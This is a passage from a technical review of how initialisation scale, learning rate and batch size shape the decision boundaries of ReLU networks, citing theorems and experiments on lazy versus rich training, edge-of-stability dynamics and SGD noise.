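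El Karoui proved the general approximation for kernel matrices in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010). Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues extended it to the kernels of fully connected networks in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022). They assume that the number of examples grows in proportion to d, that each input is a linear mixture of d independent random numbers, and that the inputs vary in every direction. In their experiment, the inputs had 1,500 dimensions and the targets came from a ReLU network with two hidden layers. A trained network with 20,000 neurons had almost the same test error as a suitably regularised linear model.

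The number of input coordinates can be much larger than the dimension that matters. In a second experiment, the inputs had 2,000 coordinates but came from two Gaussian clusters that each spanned only 200 dimensions, and the kernel method clearly beat the linear model. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) likewise finds that the limit depends on the effective dimension of the data.

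#### How many examples the quadratic part needs

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel method of this kind learns at most the linear part of the target if the number of examples is well below d². The quadratic part needs about d² examples, and the cubic part about d³. One way to see why the quadratic part needs so many is to count the products of two coordinates. There are d(d + 1)/2 of them, which is 5,050 for d = 100 and about 50 million for d = 10,000.

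*Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) notes that the same pattern holds for inputs made of random signs. For more general data, *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) calls the pattern a reasonable conjecture that is hard to prove beyond special cases.

Width matters in the lazy regime even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that, with between d and d² neurons, training only the output weights gives at most a linear fit, and training only the first layer gives at most a quadratic one. Adding neurons raises these limits, but it makes little difference once neurons have aligned.

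The limits come from lazy training, not from the architecture. Gradient descent on one neuron can efficiently learn a target that is itself a single neuron, but a lazy network with thousands of neurons can have an error that does not vanish on the same target. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues similarly point out that very wide networks can do worse than networks with few neurons.

#### What this means for the initialisation scale

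A large initialisation can therefore also lead to a nearly linear boundary when the data are high-dimensional. The cause is then too few examples rather than the alignment of neurons, so larger initial weights would not help. More than about d² examples could help, as could smaller initial weights that let the neurons turn.

This conclusion applies only to the change in output during training. By direct calculation, about 18% of the variance in a wide random ReLU network's starting output is neither constant nor linear, so a large starting output can still make the decision boundary nonlinear.

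### Linear behaviour early in training

With more than d examples, a network can still behave like a linear model at first. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved this in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* for two-layer networks trained with squared loss, whose output starts at zero. When only the first layer trains, the width and the number of examples must both exceed d by a factor of a small power of d, and the inputs must again be mixtures of independent coordinates. The network then stays close to a linear model for about (d log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. If the inputs vary by a similar amount in every direction, that is long enough for the linear model to nearly reach its best fit. When the output weights train too, the comparison model needs an extra feature that depends on the length of x.

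The kernel expansion explains the order of learning. Direct calculation shows that a wide lazy ReLU network learns the linear part of the target about d times as fast as the quadratic part. The theorem does not require the network to remain lazy afterwards, so the network can later learn a nonlinear rule.

Hu and colleagues tested this with 50-dimensional inputs, 20,000 training examples and a network of 256 neurons. The labels came from a nonlinear network with five neurons. For the first 1,000 steps, the network's training and test losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's, after which the network kept improving. This result may explain Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier explains most of a network's early performance.

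### Nearly orthogonal training points

When the dimension is much larger than the number of examples, the final boundary can be flat whatever the initialisation scale. Frei and colleagues proved this for a leaky ReLU network with fixed output weights of ±1/√m, trained by gradient flow with logistic or exponential loss. Their condition is

(smallest ‖x_i‖)² ≥ (3R²n/α³) · (largest |x_i · x_j| for i ≠ j),

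where R is the ratio of the longest input to the shortest and α is the leaky ReLU slope.

The proof starts from a known property of gradient flow. The weights converge in direction to a point where each neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs:

w_k = a_k [λ_1 y_1 φ′(w_k · x_1) x_1 + … + λ_n y_n φ′(w_k · x_n) x_n].

Frei and colleagues show that the coefficients λ_i are all positive and of comparable size. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the term containing x_i in the inner product of a positive neuron w_k with x_i outweighs all the others together, so w_k · x_i has the same sign as y_i. Every positive neuron is therefore active on exactly the positive examples. The formula then gives the same vector for all the positive neurons and another for all the negative ones. The weight matrix has rank at most two, and the decision boundary is linear.

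The plane is close to the one with the largest margin. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and α = 0.1, its margin is at least 55% of the maximum.

For Gaussian inputs, the condition requires d to be at least on the order of n², up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are very conservative. By direct calculation, 100 examples with α = 0.5 would need about 100 million dimensions. The theorem therefore explains a mechanism but does not give a practical threshold.

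Frei and colleagues apply the theorem to a noisy XOR problem in which every flat boundary has 50% test error. Gradient flow therefore ends with a network that fits the training set but does no better than guessing on test data. Glasgow's proof that SGD learns XOR applies to much larger training sets. The table compares the results, and its last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Number of examples | Training | Result on XOR-type labels | Examples if d = 10,000 |
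|---|---|---|---|
| Below about √d | Leaky ReLU, gradient flow, any initialisation (Frei and colleagues) | Flat boundary, 50% error | Below 100 |
| Well below d² | Lazy (Ghorbani and colleagues) | No useful rule learned | Well below 100 million |
| Slightly more than d | ReLU, SGD on both layers (Glasgow) | XOR rule learned | Above 10,000 |

#### Finite training time and plain ReLU

The flat boundary is reached in the limit of infinitely long training. For ordinary gradient descent, Frei and colleagues instead studied the weight matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is close to 1 when nearly all the weight vectors lie along one line. With a smoothed leaky ReLU and small enough starting weights, it falls to a constant after one step and stays bounded.

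A ReLU network of 512 neurons was also trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which do not satisfy the condition. With default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it fell to 3.25, but training and test accuracy were essentially the same. The boundary can be curved even when the stable rank is low, because a few directions are enough to bend it.

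Frei and colleagues expect that some of their conclusions, such as the flat boundary, may fail for plain ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) gives some support for distinguishing plain ReLU from leaky ReLU. For nearly orthogonal data, the paper proves that the stable rank converges to 1 with leaky ReLU, but only that it stays below a constant with ReLU.

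#### Relaxing the dimension requirement

In *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) reduce the required dimension from order n² log n to order n. They train only the first layer, using gradient descent and hinge loss. On any linearly separable training set, the network reaches zero loss in finitely many steps, and its weights, after adjusting for width, are at most a constant factor larger than those of the maximum-margin linear classifier.

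They use this to bound test error on two Gaussian clusters with some flipped training labels. If the signal separating the clusters is strong enough, the network fits the wrong labels and still classifies new inputs well. If the signal is very weak, the test error is at least 1/8. These results need far fewer dimensions than the theorem of Frei and colleagues, but they bound the size of the weights and the test error instead of describing the shape of the decision boundary.

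### Reliance on a few directions in both regimes

Morwani and colleagues proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks can ignore useful nonlinear features in either regime. Their rich-regime theorem assumes that:

- the coordinates are independent of one another given the label;
- one coordinate separates the classes linearly, with a margin γ of at least 1;
- on every other coordinate, negative examples can take the value 0 and positive examples can take both −1 and 1;
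- gradient flow converges, and the data meet some technical conditions.

The network then ends up equivalent to two neurons, with an output proportional to

φ(γx₁ + 1) − φ(1 − γx₁).

This classifier depends only on the linear coordinate, and its boundary is the plane x₁ = 0. The assumption about γ excludes small margins, so the theorem does not apply to the first section's example with three rows of points, where the linear coordinate has a margin of only 0.05.

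Their lazy-regime theorem covers a single, more specialised dataset. The first coordinate is γ for positive examples and −γ for negative ones. Every other coordinate is 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. If d is large enough and γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, the maximum-margin classifier for the infinite-width kernel predicts the class from the first coordinate alone.

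In experiments on pretrained image features, lazy networks often needed more directions than rich ones. On a ten-class set of photographs, a rich-regime network's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 75.9% when the feature components outside ten directions were replaced with those of another image. A lazy network's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% even with fifteen directions kept. On images of land birds and waterbirds, a lazy network needed six directions, while a rich one needed three.

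Standard initialisation schemes can put a network in either the rich or the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues describe their rich setting as roughly equivalent to Xavier initialisation when the network's width is much larger than the input dimension, and their lazy setting as approximately Kaiming initialisation. Two wide networks with common default initialisations can therefore differ in how much their neurons' weight vectors change direction during training.

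### Deeper networks

Ghorbani and colleagues' limits on what a kernel can learn from a given number of examples apply to fully connected networks of any depth, if the weights start as independent Gaussians and training stays lazy. Under these conditions, extra layers do not remove the need for about d² examples to learn a quadratic rule.

Hu and colleagues argue theoretically that deeper fully connected networks also behave like a linear model early in training, but their proof beyond two-layer networks covers only the kernel of a simple network with one convolutional layer. They also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in small photographs. Both matched the linear model for about 1,000 steps before departing from it.

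Much less is known about the final boundary in the rich regime. Morwani and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem. Frei and colleagues cite work suggesting that margin maximisation can favour low-rank weight matrices in sufficiently deep ReLU networks, but low rank is weaker evidence of a flat boundary in a deep network than in a shallow one. If every first-layer neuron points along v or −v, the network depends only on v · x, but a second hidden layer with constant terms can compute |v · x| − 1, whose boundary is two parallel planes. Aligned first-layer neurons are therefore not enough to show that a deep network's boundary is flat, and the predictions need testing directly.

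## Choosing the learning rate

Most of the proofs so far use gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. The step size η can change which function the network learns and how quickly it learns it. Large steps stop gradient descent from settling where the loss curves sharply, which can rule out functions with strong bends. But they can also lead a network to learn a nonlinear feature that it would barely learn with small steps.

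### Why the step size limits the curvature

Close to a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic. If its curvature in some direction is λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the minimum but land closer to it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and they land further away each time.

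Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01 and 20 for η = 0.1. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that SGD must meet the same condition, because its average step near a minimum is the gradient descent step.

Networks often train at this limit, a regime called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss falls unevenly.

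Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Threshold Neurons via the "Edge of Stability"*, analyse a small example with two weights, x and y, and a loss that depends only on their product and is lowest when xy = 0. Gradient flow keeps y² − x² constant, and the curvature where it ends equals that constant, which is 7 when it starts from (3, 4) and 27 when it starts from (3, 6). With η = 1/4, the limit on the curvature is 8. Gradient descent from (3, 4) stays close to gradient flow. From (3, 6), it follows gradient flow at first, but then x jumps back and forth across zero while y shrinks, until the curvature has fallen to about 8 instead of the 27 that gradient flow predicts.

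### Large steps favour smoother functions

Mulayoff and colleagues worked out what the limit means for a two-layer ReLU network with a single input. The function such a network computes consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Let Δ_j be the change in slope at the bend located at z_j. Suppose the network fits every training point, the loss is half the mean squared error, and no bend falls exactly on a training point. If SGD can settle at this function, then

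|Δ_1| g(z_1) + |Δ_2| g(z_2) + … ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weight g(z) is the smaller of two quantities, one for the data on each side of z. For the left side it is

P(X < z)² · E[z − X | X < z] · √(1 + E[X | X < z]²),

where X is a random training input, and the right side has the mirror-image formula. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre, 0.02 at 0.5 and 0.0002 at 0.9. The learning rate therefore restricts bends in the middle of the data much more than bends near the edge, and it does not restrict bends outside the data at all.

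The proof compares two bounds on the largest curvature. When the fit is perfect, this curvature is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum above, whichever weights produce the function. It must also be at most 2/η. The result does not depend on the width or the starting weights.

The limit can exclude a nonlinear rule. For example, if the training points −1, 0 and 1 have targets 1, −1 and 1, direct calculation shows that any function that fits them exactly has a weighted sum of at least 0.63. SGD therefore cannot settle at such a function if η is above 0.89. The limit is loose at smaller learning rates. With evenly spread inputs and η = 0.1, it still allows a single bend at the centre to change the slope by as much as 68.

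Mulayoff and colleagues also tripled the learning rate when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The training loss jumped, and the network then settled at a different, smoother function that still fitted the data.

When a bend falls on a training point, the bound gains an extra term, which is small if the network has few neurons beyond the minimum it needs.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) drops the assumption that the network fits the training data perfectly. With noisy labels, every function that passes through all the training points is a very sharp minimum, so a large learning rate keeps the network from fitting the noise.

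#### More than one input dimension

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to networks with several inputs, again for squared loss and a perfect fit. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021), Ma and Ying show that low curvature also limits how quickly the network's output changes with its input.

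The restriction becomes much weaker as the dimension grows. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that the gap between training and test error still shrinks with more data, but very slowly. Their lower bound on the error is proportional to n^(−2/(d+1)) for n examples in d dimensions. Halving this bound takes about 45 times as much data when d = 10 and about 1,400 times as much when d = 20.

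A large learning rate does not guarantee a smooth function, let alone a flat boundary, when the data have many input dimensions, because a neuron adds little curvature to the loss if it is active on only a few training points. In high dimensions it is easy to find a direction in which only a few points stick out, so a neuron can fit those points with large weights and still satisfy the 2/η limit on curvature. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. In one of their experiments, a network trained with a large learning rate had a mean squared error of about 1.1, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with an L2 penalty.

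### Why logistic loss is different

These results use squared loss, where a perfect fit is a minimum at finite weights. Logistic loss has no such minimum if the network can classify every training point correctly, and its curvature approaches zero as the outputs grow. As a function of q = y f(x), the curvature is 0.25 at q = 0, 0.0066 at q = 5 and 0.000045 at q = 10. Larger outputs can therefore bring the loss curvature below 2/η without making the network any smoother.

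Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, made this precise. For n equally spaced points on a line, with any labels at all, they construct a network that classifies every point correctly with outputs of size γ. Its largest curvature is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For 100 points and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004, so even an extremely jagged function can satisfy the limit at any practical learning rate.

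Gradient descent sometimes finds such functions. Qiao and Wang gave ten points random labels and trained a network of 20 neurons with η = 1 for 100,000 steps. The network fitted the labels, and its largest curvature fell towards zero instead of staying near 2.

The smoothing effect returns if the network's predictions stay uncertain for some of the data, as they usually do when the classes overlap and there are many examples. Qiao and Wang proved a version of the earlier bound that applies between the leftmost and rightmost points where the output is small. If half of the training points have outputs between −1 and 1, the bound is about ten times looser than for squared loss and has an extra term for the remaining training loss.

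One experiment used inputs between −2 and 2 with random labels. The log-odds of a positive label were 1 − |x|, so the best rule is to predict the positive class between −1 and 1. A network of 400 neurons trained with a learning rate of 0.01 learned a function with many bends that followed the noise, while rates of 0.8 or 1 gave much simpler functions. The excess test error fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. Small rates led to overfitting, while very large ones can restrict training to functions too simple to match the true one. The best function here still has a bend, so making the learned function smoother does not have to produce a linear classifier.

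### When large steps make a nonlinear feature learnable

Ahn and colleagues studied a problem in which the network needs large steps to move away from a linear rule. Each input has d coordinates of Gaussian noise. One coordinate, chosen at random for each example, also contains a signal of λ for the positive class or −λ for the negative class. The network is

f(x) = a⁺ [φ(x_1 + b) + … + φ(x_d + b)] + a⁻ [φ(−x_1 + b) + … + φ(−x_d + b)],

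where φ is ReLU and all the neurons share the bias b.

If b = 0 and a⁻ = −a⁺, the two sums combine into a⁺(x_1 + … + x_d), which is linear. The noise from all d coordinates then mostly obscures the signal. If b is negative, each neuron outputs zero for inputs smaller than |b|, which removes most of the noise but keeps most of the signal. Ahn and colleagues call these threshold neurons, and they make the boundary nonlinear.

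#### How the oscillation lowers the bias

Noise alone produces an average output of A g(b), where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻) and g(b) is the average of φ(z + b) over standard Gaussian noise z. (This g is unrelated to the weight in the previous bound.) This average output is the same for both classes, so it only increases the loss, and training pushes A towards zero.

The curvature in this direction is d² g(b)²/2, which equals d²/(4π) when b = 0. Setting it equal to 2/η gives the threshold

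η = 8π/d²,

or about 0.0006 for d = 200.

Below the threshold, A shrinks smoothly to zero, and the gradient for b vanishes before b has moved much. Above the threshold, A overshoots zero and keeps changing sign. Each swing lowers b, whether A is positive or negative, and this continues until the neurons are active on so little of the noise that the curvature drops below 2/η.

The table shows the bias at which the oscillation can stop for d = 200 and λ = 3. The last column gives the test accuracy at that bias, calculated directly assuming a⁻ = −a⁺.

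| Learning rate | Bias at which oscillation can stop | Accuracy at that bias |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0006 | About 0 | 58% |
| 0.0025 | −0.5 | 61% |
| 0.01 | −0.9 | 63% |

Training can lower the bias further, and a bias of −1.5 would give about 69% accuracy. Ahn and colleagues trained the network on 300 examples and found a sharp change close to the predicted threshold, with the size of the bias and the test accuracy both increasing at higher learning rates. The accuracy plot in the version submitted for review spans about 58% to 68%, which matches these calculations.

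In the experiments, the learning rate times the number of steps was fixed at 10, so the runs with large steps did not train for longer. The comparison does not rule out that small steps would eventually lower the bias. The proof covers a simplified model of the early phase, in which only A and b change and the signal plays no part.

Larger learning rates also gave more negative biases in a 2,000-neuron network that had to learn the signal directions itself, and in an 18-layer network trained on photographs, both with gradient descent and with SGD.

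A network can meet the limit on curvature by smoothing, which removes bends, or by forming threshold neurons, which are active on fewer inputs. Threshold neurons help in this problem because the neurons were passing on noise from the inputs where they are now inactive. In the experiment of Liang and colleagues, they do harm because the few inputs on which a neuron stays active are individual training points.

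#### Weak and spurious features

Lu, Wu and colleagues proved a related result in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023). With large steps, SGD learns a weak feature that small steps leave close to its starting value.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested the idea on image data. Their datasets pair a simple feature that usually matches the label with a harder one that always does. In one dataset, each image contains a dim digit that determines the label and a bright digit that matches the label in 97.5% of the training images but is uninformative in the test images.

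Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate on the test images. The same pattern appeared across several datasets, architectures and optimisers. The paper's main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to training examples on which the two features disagree and the network is confidently wrong. A calculation with two-class logistic loss shows why confidence could matter. Suppose the network classifies by the bright digit and is right on 97.5% of examples and wrong on 2.5%. If its outputs have size 1, the examples it gets right have about 14 times as much total weight in the gradient as those it gets wrong. If its outputs have size 5, the examples it gets wrong have almost four times as much total weight as those it gets right, so the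 gradient mostly pushes the network away from the simple feature.

Like the shuffling tests, these experiments do not show the shape of the boundary. Shah and colleagues also found in their grid search that large steps do not always help.

### A worked example with two neurons

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, follow large-step training all the way to the final boundary. There are three training points, at −1, 0 and 1, with labels +, − and +. No single cut separates the classes. The network is

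f(x) = φ(wx + b) + φ(−wx + b) + c,

where φ is ReLU, and training adjusts w, b and c by gradient descent on the sum of the three logistic losses.

What happens depends on the relative sizes of w and b:

- If |w| > |b|, each outer point activates exactly one neuron. Nguyen and colleagues call this region the active cone, and every perfect classifier lies in it.
- If b > |w|, both neurons are active on all three points. Their slopes cancel, so the network gives the same output everywhere on the data.
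- If b ≤ −|w|, neither neuron is active on any of the points. This is the dead region.

In the dead region, the gradients for w and b are exactly zero, so those weights never change again. Only c continues to train, and the best constant output predicts the positive class everywhere, so the loss cannot fall below ln(27/4), about 1.91.

#### Where the boundary ends up

Inside the active cone, the outer points have q = |w| + b + c. The middle point has q = −c if b is negative and q = −2b − c if b is positive. The loss is therefore that of an ordinary logistic regression whose features change when b changes sign. With η = 1, starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and c = 0, the first two steps take b to −0.15 and then to 0.31. The bias b keeps changing sign but gradually settles at zero.

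Nguyen and colleagues proved that if training stays in the active cone at a constant learning rate, then after t steps the output approaches

f(x) ≈ (2|x| − 1) ln(ηt) + (1 − |x|) ln 3

for x between −1 and 1. The first term eventually dominates, so the boundary converges to |x| = 1/2, halfway between the classes. The learning rate affects how fast the boundary gets there but not where it ends. Convergence is slow. By this formula, the boundary is at about 0.46 when ηt = 1,000 and 0.48 when ηt = 1,000,000. The loss falls as 5/(ηt).

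The bound for squared loss ruled out an exact fit to these three points above η = 0.89. With logistic loss, a learning rate of 1 works from this starting point, even though it is equivalent to a rate of 3 on the average loss because the loss here is summed over the points.

#### What happens when the steps are too large

Training stays in the active cone if η is at most |w|/2, or if η is at most 1 and 2c < |w| + b. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In runs starting from b = |w|/2 and c = 0, the network entered the dead region when the learning rate was too large for the starting weights.

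Even larger steps succeed from some starting points. With w = 0.2, b = 0.1, c = −0.1 and η = 64, the loss, calculated directly, rises from 1.9 to 24 on the first step and falls to 0.0005 on the second. Nguyen and colleagues proved that this happens for a range of starting points when η is large enough. A spike in the loss therefore does not mean the run has failed.

The sudden drop, however, leaves the boundary at |x| = 0.86 after those two steps, only 0.14 from the outer points. With η = 1, the loss takes roughly 10,000 steps to reach the same value, 0.0005, and the boundary is then at about 0.47, so the two networks have very different input margins.

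#### How far the example extends

Constraining the two neurons to have opposite weights helps this network find the right answer. When Nguyen and colleagues let the two weights vary independently, even gradient flow could leave the active cone. They could then prove convergence for learning rates up to 1, but only from starting points already close to the maximum-margin solution.

They also trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the training data, and the other 7 ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

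### Sweeping the learning rate

A sweep should use learning rates spaced by a constant factor, such as 2 or 3, and continue upwards until training fails. Each rate needs several random seeds, because the same settings can train successfully from one initialisation and produce a dead network from another. Changing η at a fixed batch size also changes the amount of SGD noise, so full-batch runs are useful when feasible.

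#### Comparing the runs

Comparing runs after the same number of steps can be misleading, since a run with a small learning rate may look nearly linear only because it is still in the early, linear phase of training. It is better to compare networks saved when they first reach chosen training losses, such as 0.1 and 0.01. If the runs reach very different losses, a useful second check is to compare them at equal values of η times the number of steps, as Ahn and colleagues did.

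Networks with the same training loss can have different decision boundaries, as the two-neuron example shows. The comparison should therefore also test the boundary directly, for example by examining predictions along line segments between training points.

Some good runs may also never reach the chosen training loss. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe a linear regression problem in which a single pass of SGD with a large learning rate gives low test error but high training error. Test error is therefore worth recording throughout each run.

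#### Checking for dead neurons

A neuron is dead if it is inactive on every training example. Counting dead neurons at each checkpoint shows whether a large learning rate has effectively narrowed the network. If all the hidden neurons die, the output is constant, and the average logistic loss cannot fall below 0.69 when the classes are balanced. Unlike a network that starts slowly from small weights, a dead ReLU layer does not recover with more training. Leaky ReLU avoids the problem because inactive neurons still receive a gradient.

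Momentum and weight decay can make a learning rate unsafe. In the two-neuron example, one set of starting points is guaranteed to stay in the active cone for learning rates up to

(1 − √β)²/(1 + ρ),

where β is the momentum and ρ is the strength of the L2 penalty. With neither, the limit is 1. With a momentum of 0.9 and no penalty, it is 0.0026. Larger rates may still work, but a sweep done without momentum does not show which rates are safe with it.

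#### Reading the result

It also helps to compare the largest curvature of the loss with the stability limit, 2/η, during training. If the curvature stays far below the limit throughout, the limit is unlikely to be shaping the boundary. With logistic loss, the comparison has to cover the whole run, because the curvature may reach the limit early and then fall as the network's predictions become more confident.

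If the curvature reaches 2/η and the boundary has fewer bends at higher learning rates, large steps are probably smoothing the function. A lower rate may then recover a useful nonlinear rule, but it may also fit noise, so test accuracy is needed to tell which has happened. If higher rates instead give more negative biases, a more nonlinear boundary and better test accuracy, the network is probably learning threshold neurons, and the best rate is probably just below the one at which whole runs start to fail. If the boundary stays nearly linear at every rate where training succeeds, as in Shah and colleagues' search, changing the learning rate alone is unlikely to make it nonlinear.

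## Choosing the batch size

Changing the batch size changes the noise in SGD but not the step size, whereas raising the learning rate increases both. A nearly linear boundary can form without batch noise, as it does in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments with gradient descent and in the theorems about gradient flow. It can also form when there is noise. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies SGD on one example at a time, the noisiest case. It proves that if the targets come from a linear function, the inputs are Gaussian and the starting weights are small enough, every neuron's weight vector ends up close to one of two opposite directions.

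### Why noise depends on learning rate over batch size

A batch gradient is an average over B randomly chosen examples. If the gradients of single examples have covariance Σ, the average has covariance Σ/B, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. Each step multiplies that error by η and so adds η²Σ/B to the variance of the weights. Covering a training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) takes t/η steps. If the gradients change little over that time, the total added variance is

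(t/η) · η²Σ/B = t · (η/B) · Σ.

This is why researchers usually measure SGD noise by η/B, which some of them call the temperature.

For example, take a single weight whose loss has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 10. Suppose the gradients of single examples scatter around the true gradient with a standard deviation of 4. SGD then keeps fluctuating around the minimum, and by direct calculation the variance of the weight is

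(η/B) · 16 / (10 · (2 − 10η)).

| Learning rate | Batch size | η/B | Typical distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.000625 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 0.00016 | 0.011 |
| 0.04 | 64 | 0.000625 | 0.025 |
| 0.19 | 304 | 0.000625 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 320 | 0.000625 | Does not settle |

Multiplying both the learning rate η and the batch size B by four barely changes the result. This scaling rule fails as η approaches the stability limit of 0.2, which is 2 divided by the curvature.

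The rule also needs adjusting in some common situations. If the batch is a large share of the training set and contains no repeats, the noise is smaller than η/B implies, and it is zero when the batch is the full training set. With momentum m, the effective learning rate is η/(1 − m), so a momentum of 0.9 makes the noise ten times as large. Batch normalisation makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch, so the rule's derivation no longer holds.

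### Three regimes and a critical batch size

Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, worked out where η/B controls the outcome of training. They began with a linear classifier on inputs with 128 coordinates. The sign of the first coordinate, x₁, determines the label, and the others are Gaussian noise. Training starts from zero weights, uses a hinge loss that vanishes once q = y f(x) reaches a margin κ, and stops when every training point has reached that margin.

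SGD noise gives the classifier random weights on the 127 useless coordinates, and their size is proportional to η/B. To classify a training point correctly, the weight on x₁ has to outweigh their contribution, which is hardest for points close to the true boundary. If the density of points near the boundary is proportional to |x₁|^χ, the closest of P training points lies at a distance of about P^(−γ), where γ = 1/(1 + χ). The weight on x₁ therefore has to grow to about (η/B)P^γ. This leads to three regimes:

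- **Noise-dominated.** With small batches and enough noise, the final weights depend on η and B only through η/B.
- **Gradient descent.** When η/B is small compared with κ, the random weights hardly matter. The margin fixes the final weights, and neither η nor B has much effect.
- **Dominated by the first step.** The first step alone gives x₁ a weight of about η. If this exceeds (η/B)P^γ, the final weights depend on η but not on B.

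Setting η equal to (η/B)P^γ gives the critical batch size, which is proportional to P^γ. When χ = 1, quadrupling the number of training examples P doubles the critical batch size. Above this size, runs with the same η/B no longer have the same outcome.

The same three regimes appeared in a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and in a convolutional network trained to tell animals from other objects. The critical batch size of the fully connected network grew roughly as P^0.2 for a very small margin and P^0.4 for a margin of 1. With 16 times as many examples, it would be about 1.7 times as large for the very small margin and 3 times as large for the margin of 1.

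SGD noise lowered the test error in some of these experiments, but not always for the same reason. With a margin of 1, the fully connected network did best in the noise-dominated regime, even when the researchers stopped every run at its best moment. For the convolutional network, gradient descent matched noisy SGD when runs were stopped at their best moment, so the noise had mainly prevented overfitting. The linear classifier had its lowest test error with full-batch training and a large learning rate.

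In the linear classifier, weight decay eventually removed the regime dominated by the first step, and large batches then ended at the same weights as small batches with the same η/B.

#### What happened to the boundary

The phase diagrams plot test error and how strongly the output agrees with the label, which give little information about the shape of the decision boundary. The linear classifier's boundary is flat in every regime.

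Sclocchi and Wyart also trained the five-layer network on the data with labels given by the sign of x₁. The true boundary is then a plane and the labels contain no errors, so the test error is the share of inputs that the network puts on the wrong side of that plane. Above a threshold, more noise lowered the test error, so the learned boundary became more nearly linear. The first layer also became more sensitive to x₁ relative to the other coordinates. Because the correct rule in this task was linear, the result does not show whether noise would also flatten the boundary when the correct rule is nonlinear.

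Most evidence suggests that changing the batch size does not help networks learn a nonlinear rule when the data favour one. Shah and colleagues tried batch sizes from 4 to 256 in the search described earlier, and no network replaced the blurred linear coordinate with the more accurate slabs.

### When noise helps

In their companion study, Sclocchi and colleagues varied the noise, the output multiplier (which acts like the initialisation scale) and the number of training examples. They kept batches small enough for η/B to control the noise, and trained every run until the hinge loss was exactly zero.

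Test error was lowest in the rich regime, at a noise level proportional to the largest level at which training was stable. In the lazy regime, the effect of noise depended on the task and the amount of data. For the fully connected network on digits, increasing the noise first raised the error slightly and then lowered it. In the photograph task from the section on initialisation scale, more noise only raised the error, but with a larger training set the error rose and then fell.

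The noise level at which the lazy networks began to improve was roughly proportional to 1/√P, so quadrupling the number of examples P roughly halved it. At about that level, the total change in the weights became comparable to their starting size, so the networks were leaving the lazy regime. A noise level that is too low to help on a small dataset can therefore help on a larger one.

Noise also lengthens training. In the lazy regime, the time needed to fit every example was roughly proportional to (η/B) · P^1.3, where η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, sets the noise and P is the number of training examples. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore multiplied the time by about six.

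The study includes plots of the boundary for a network with one hidden layer and two input features. More noise and more training points each made the output change more steeply across the boundary, but only more training points brought the boundary closer to the true one.

### How noise could simplify a network

Das and colleagues point out that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. The studies of mechanisms below measured weights, rank, sparsity or the order of learning, but not the shape of a decision boundary.

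#### A penalty on disagreement between examples

For small learning rates, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖² + (η/4B) V(θ),

where V is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the full gradient. The middle term comes from taking finite steps, so gradient descent has it too. Only the last term comes from batch noise. It favours weights at which the examples agree about which way to move.

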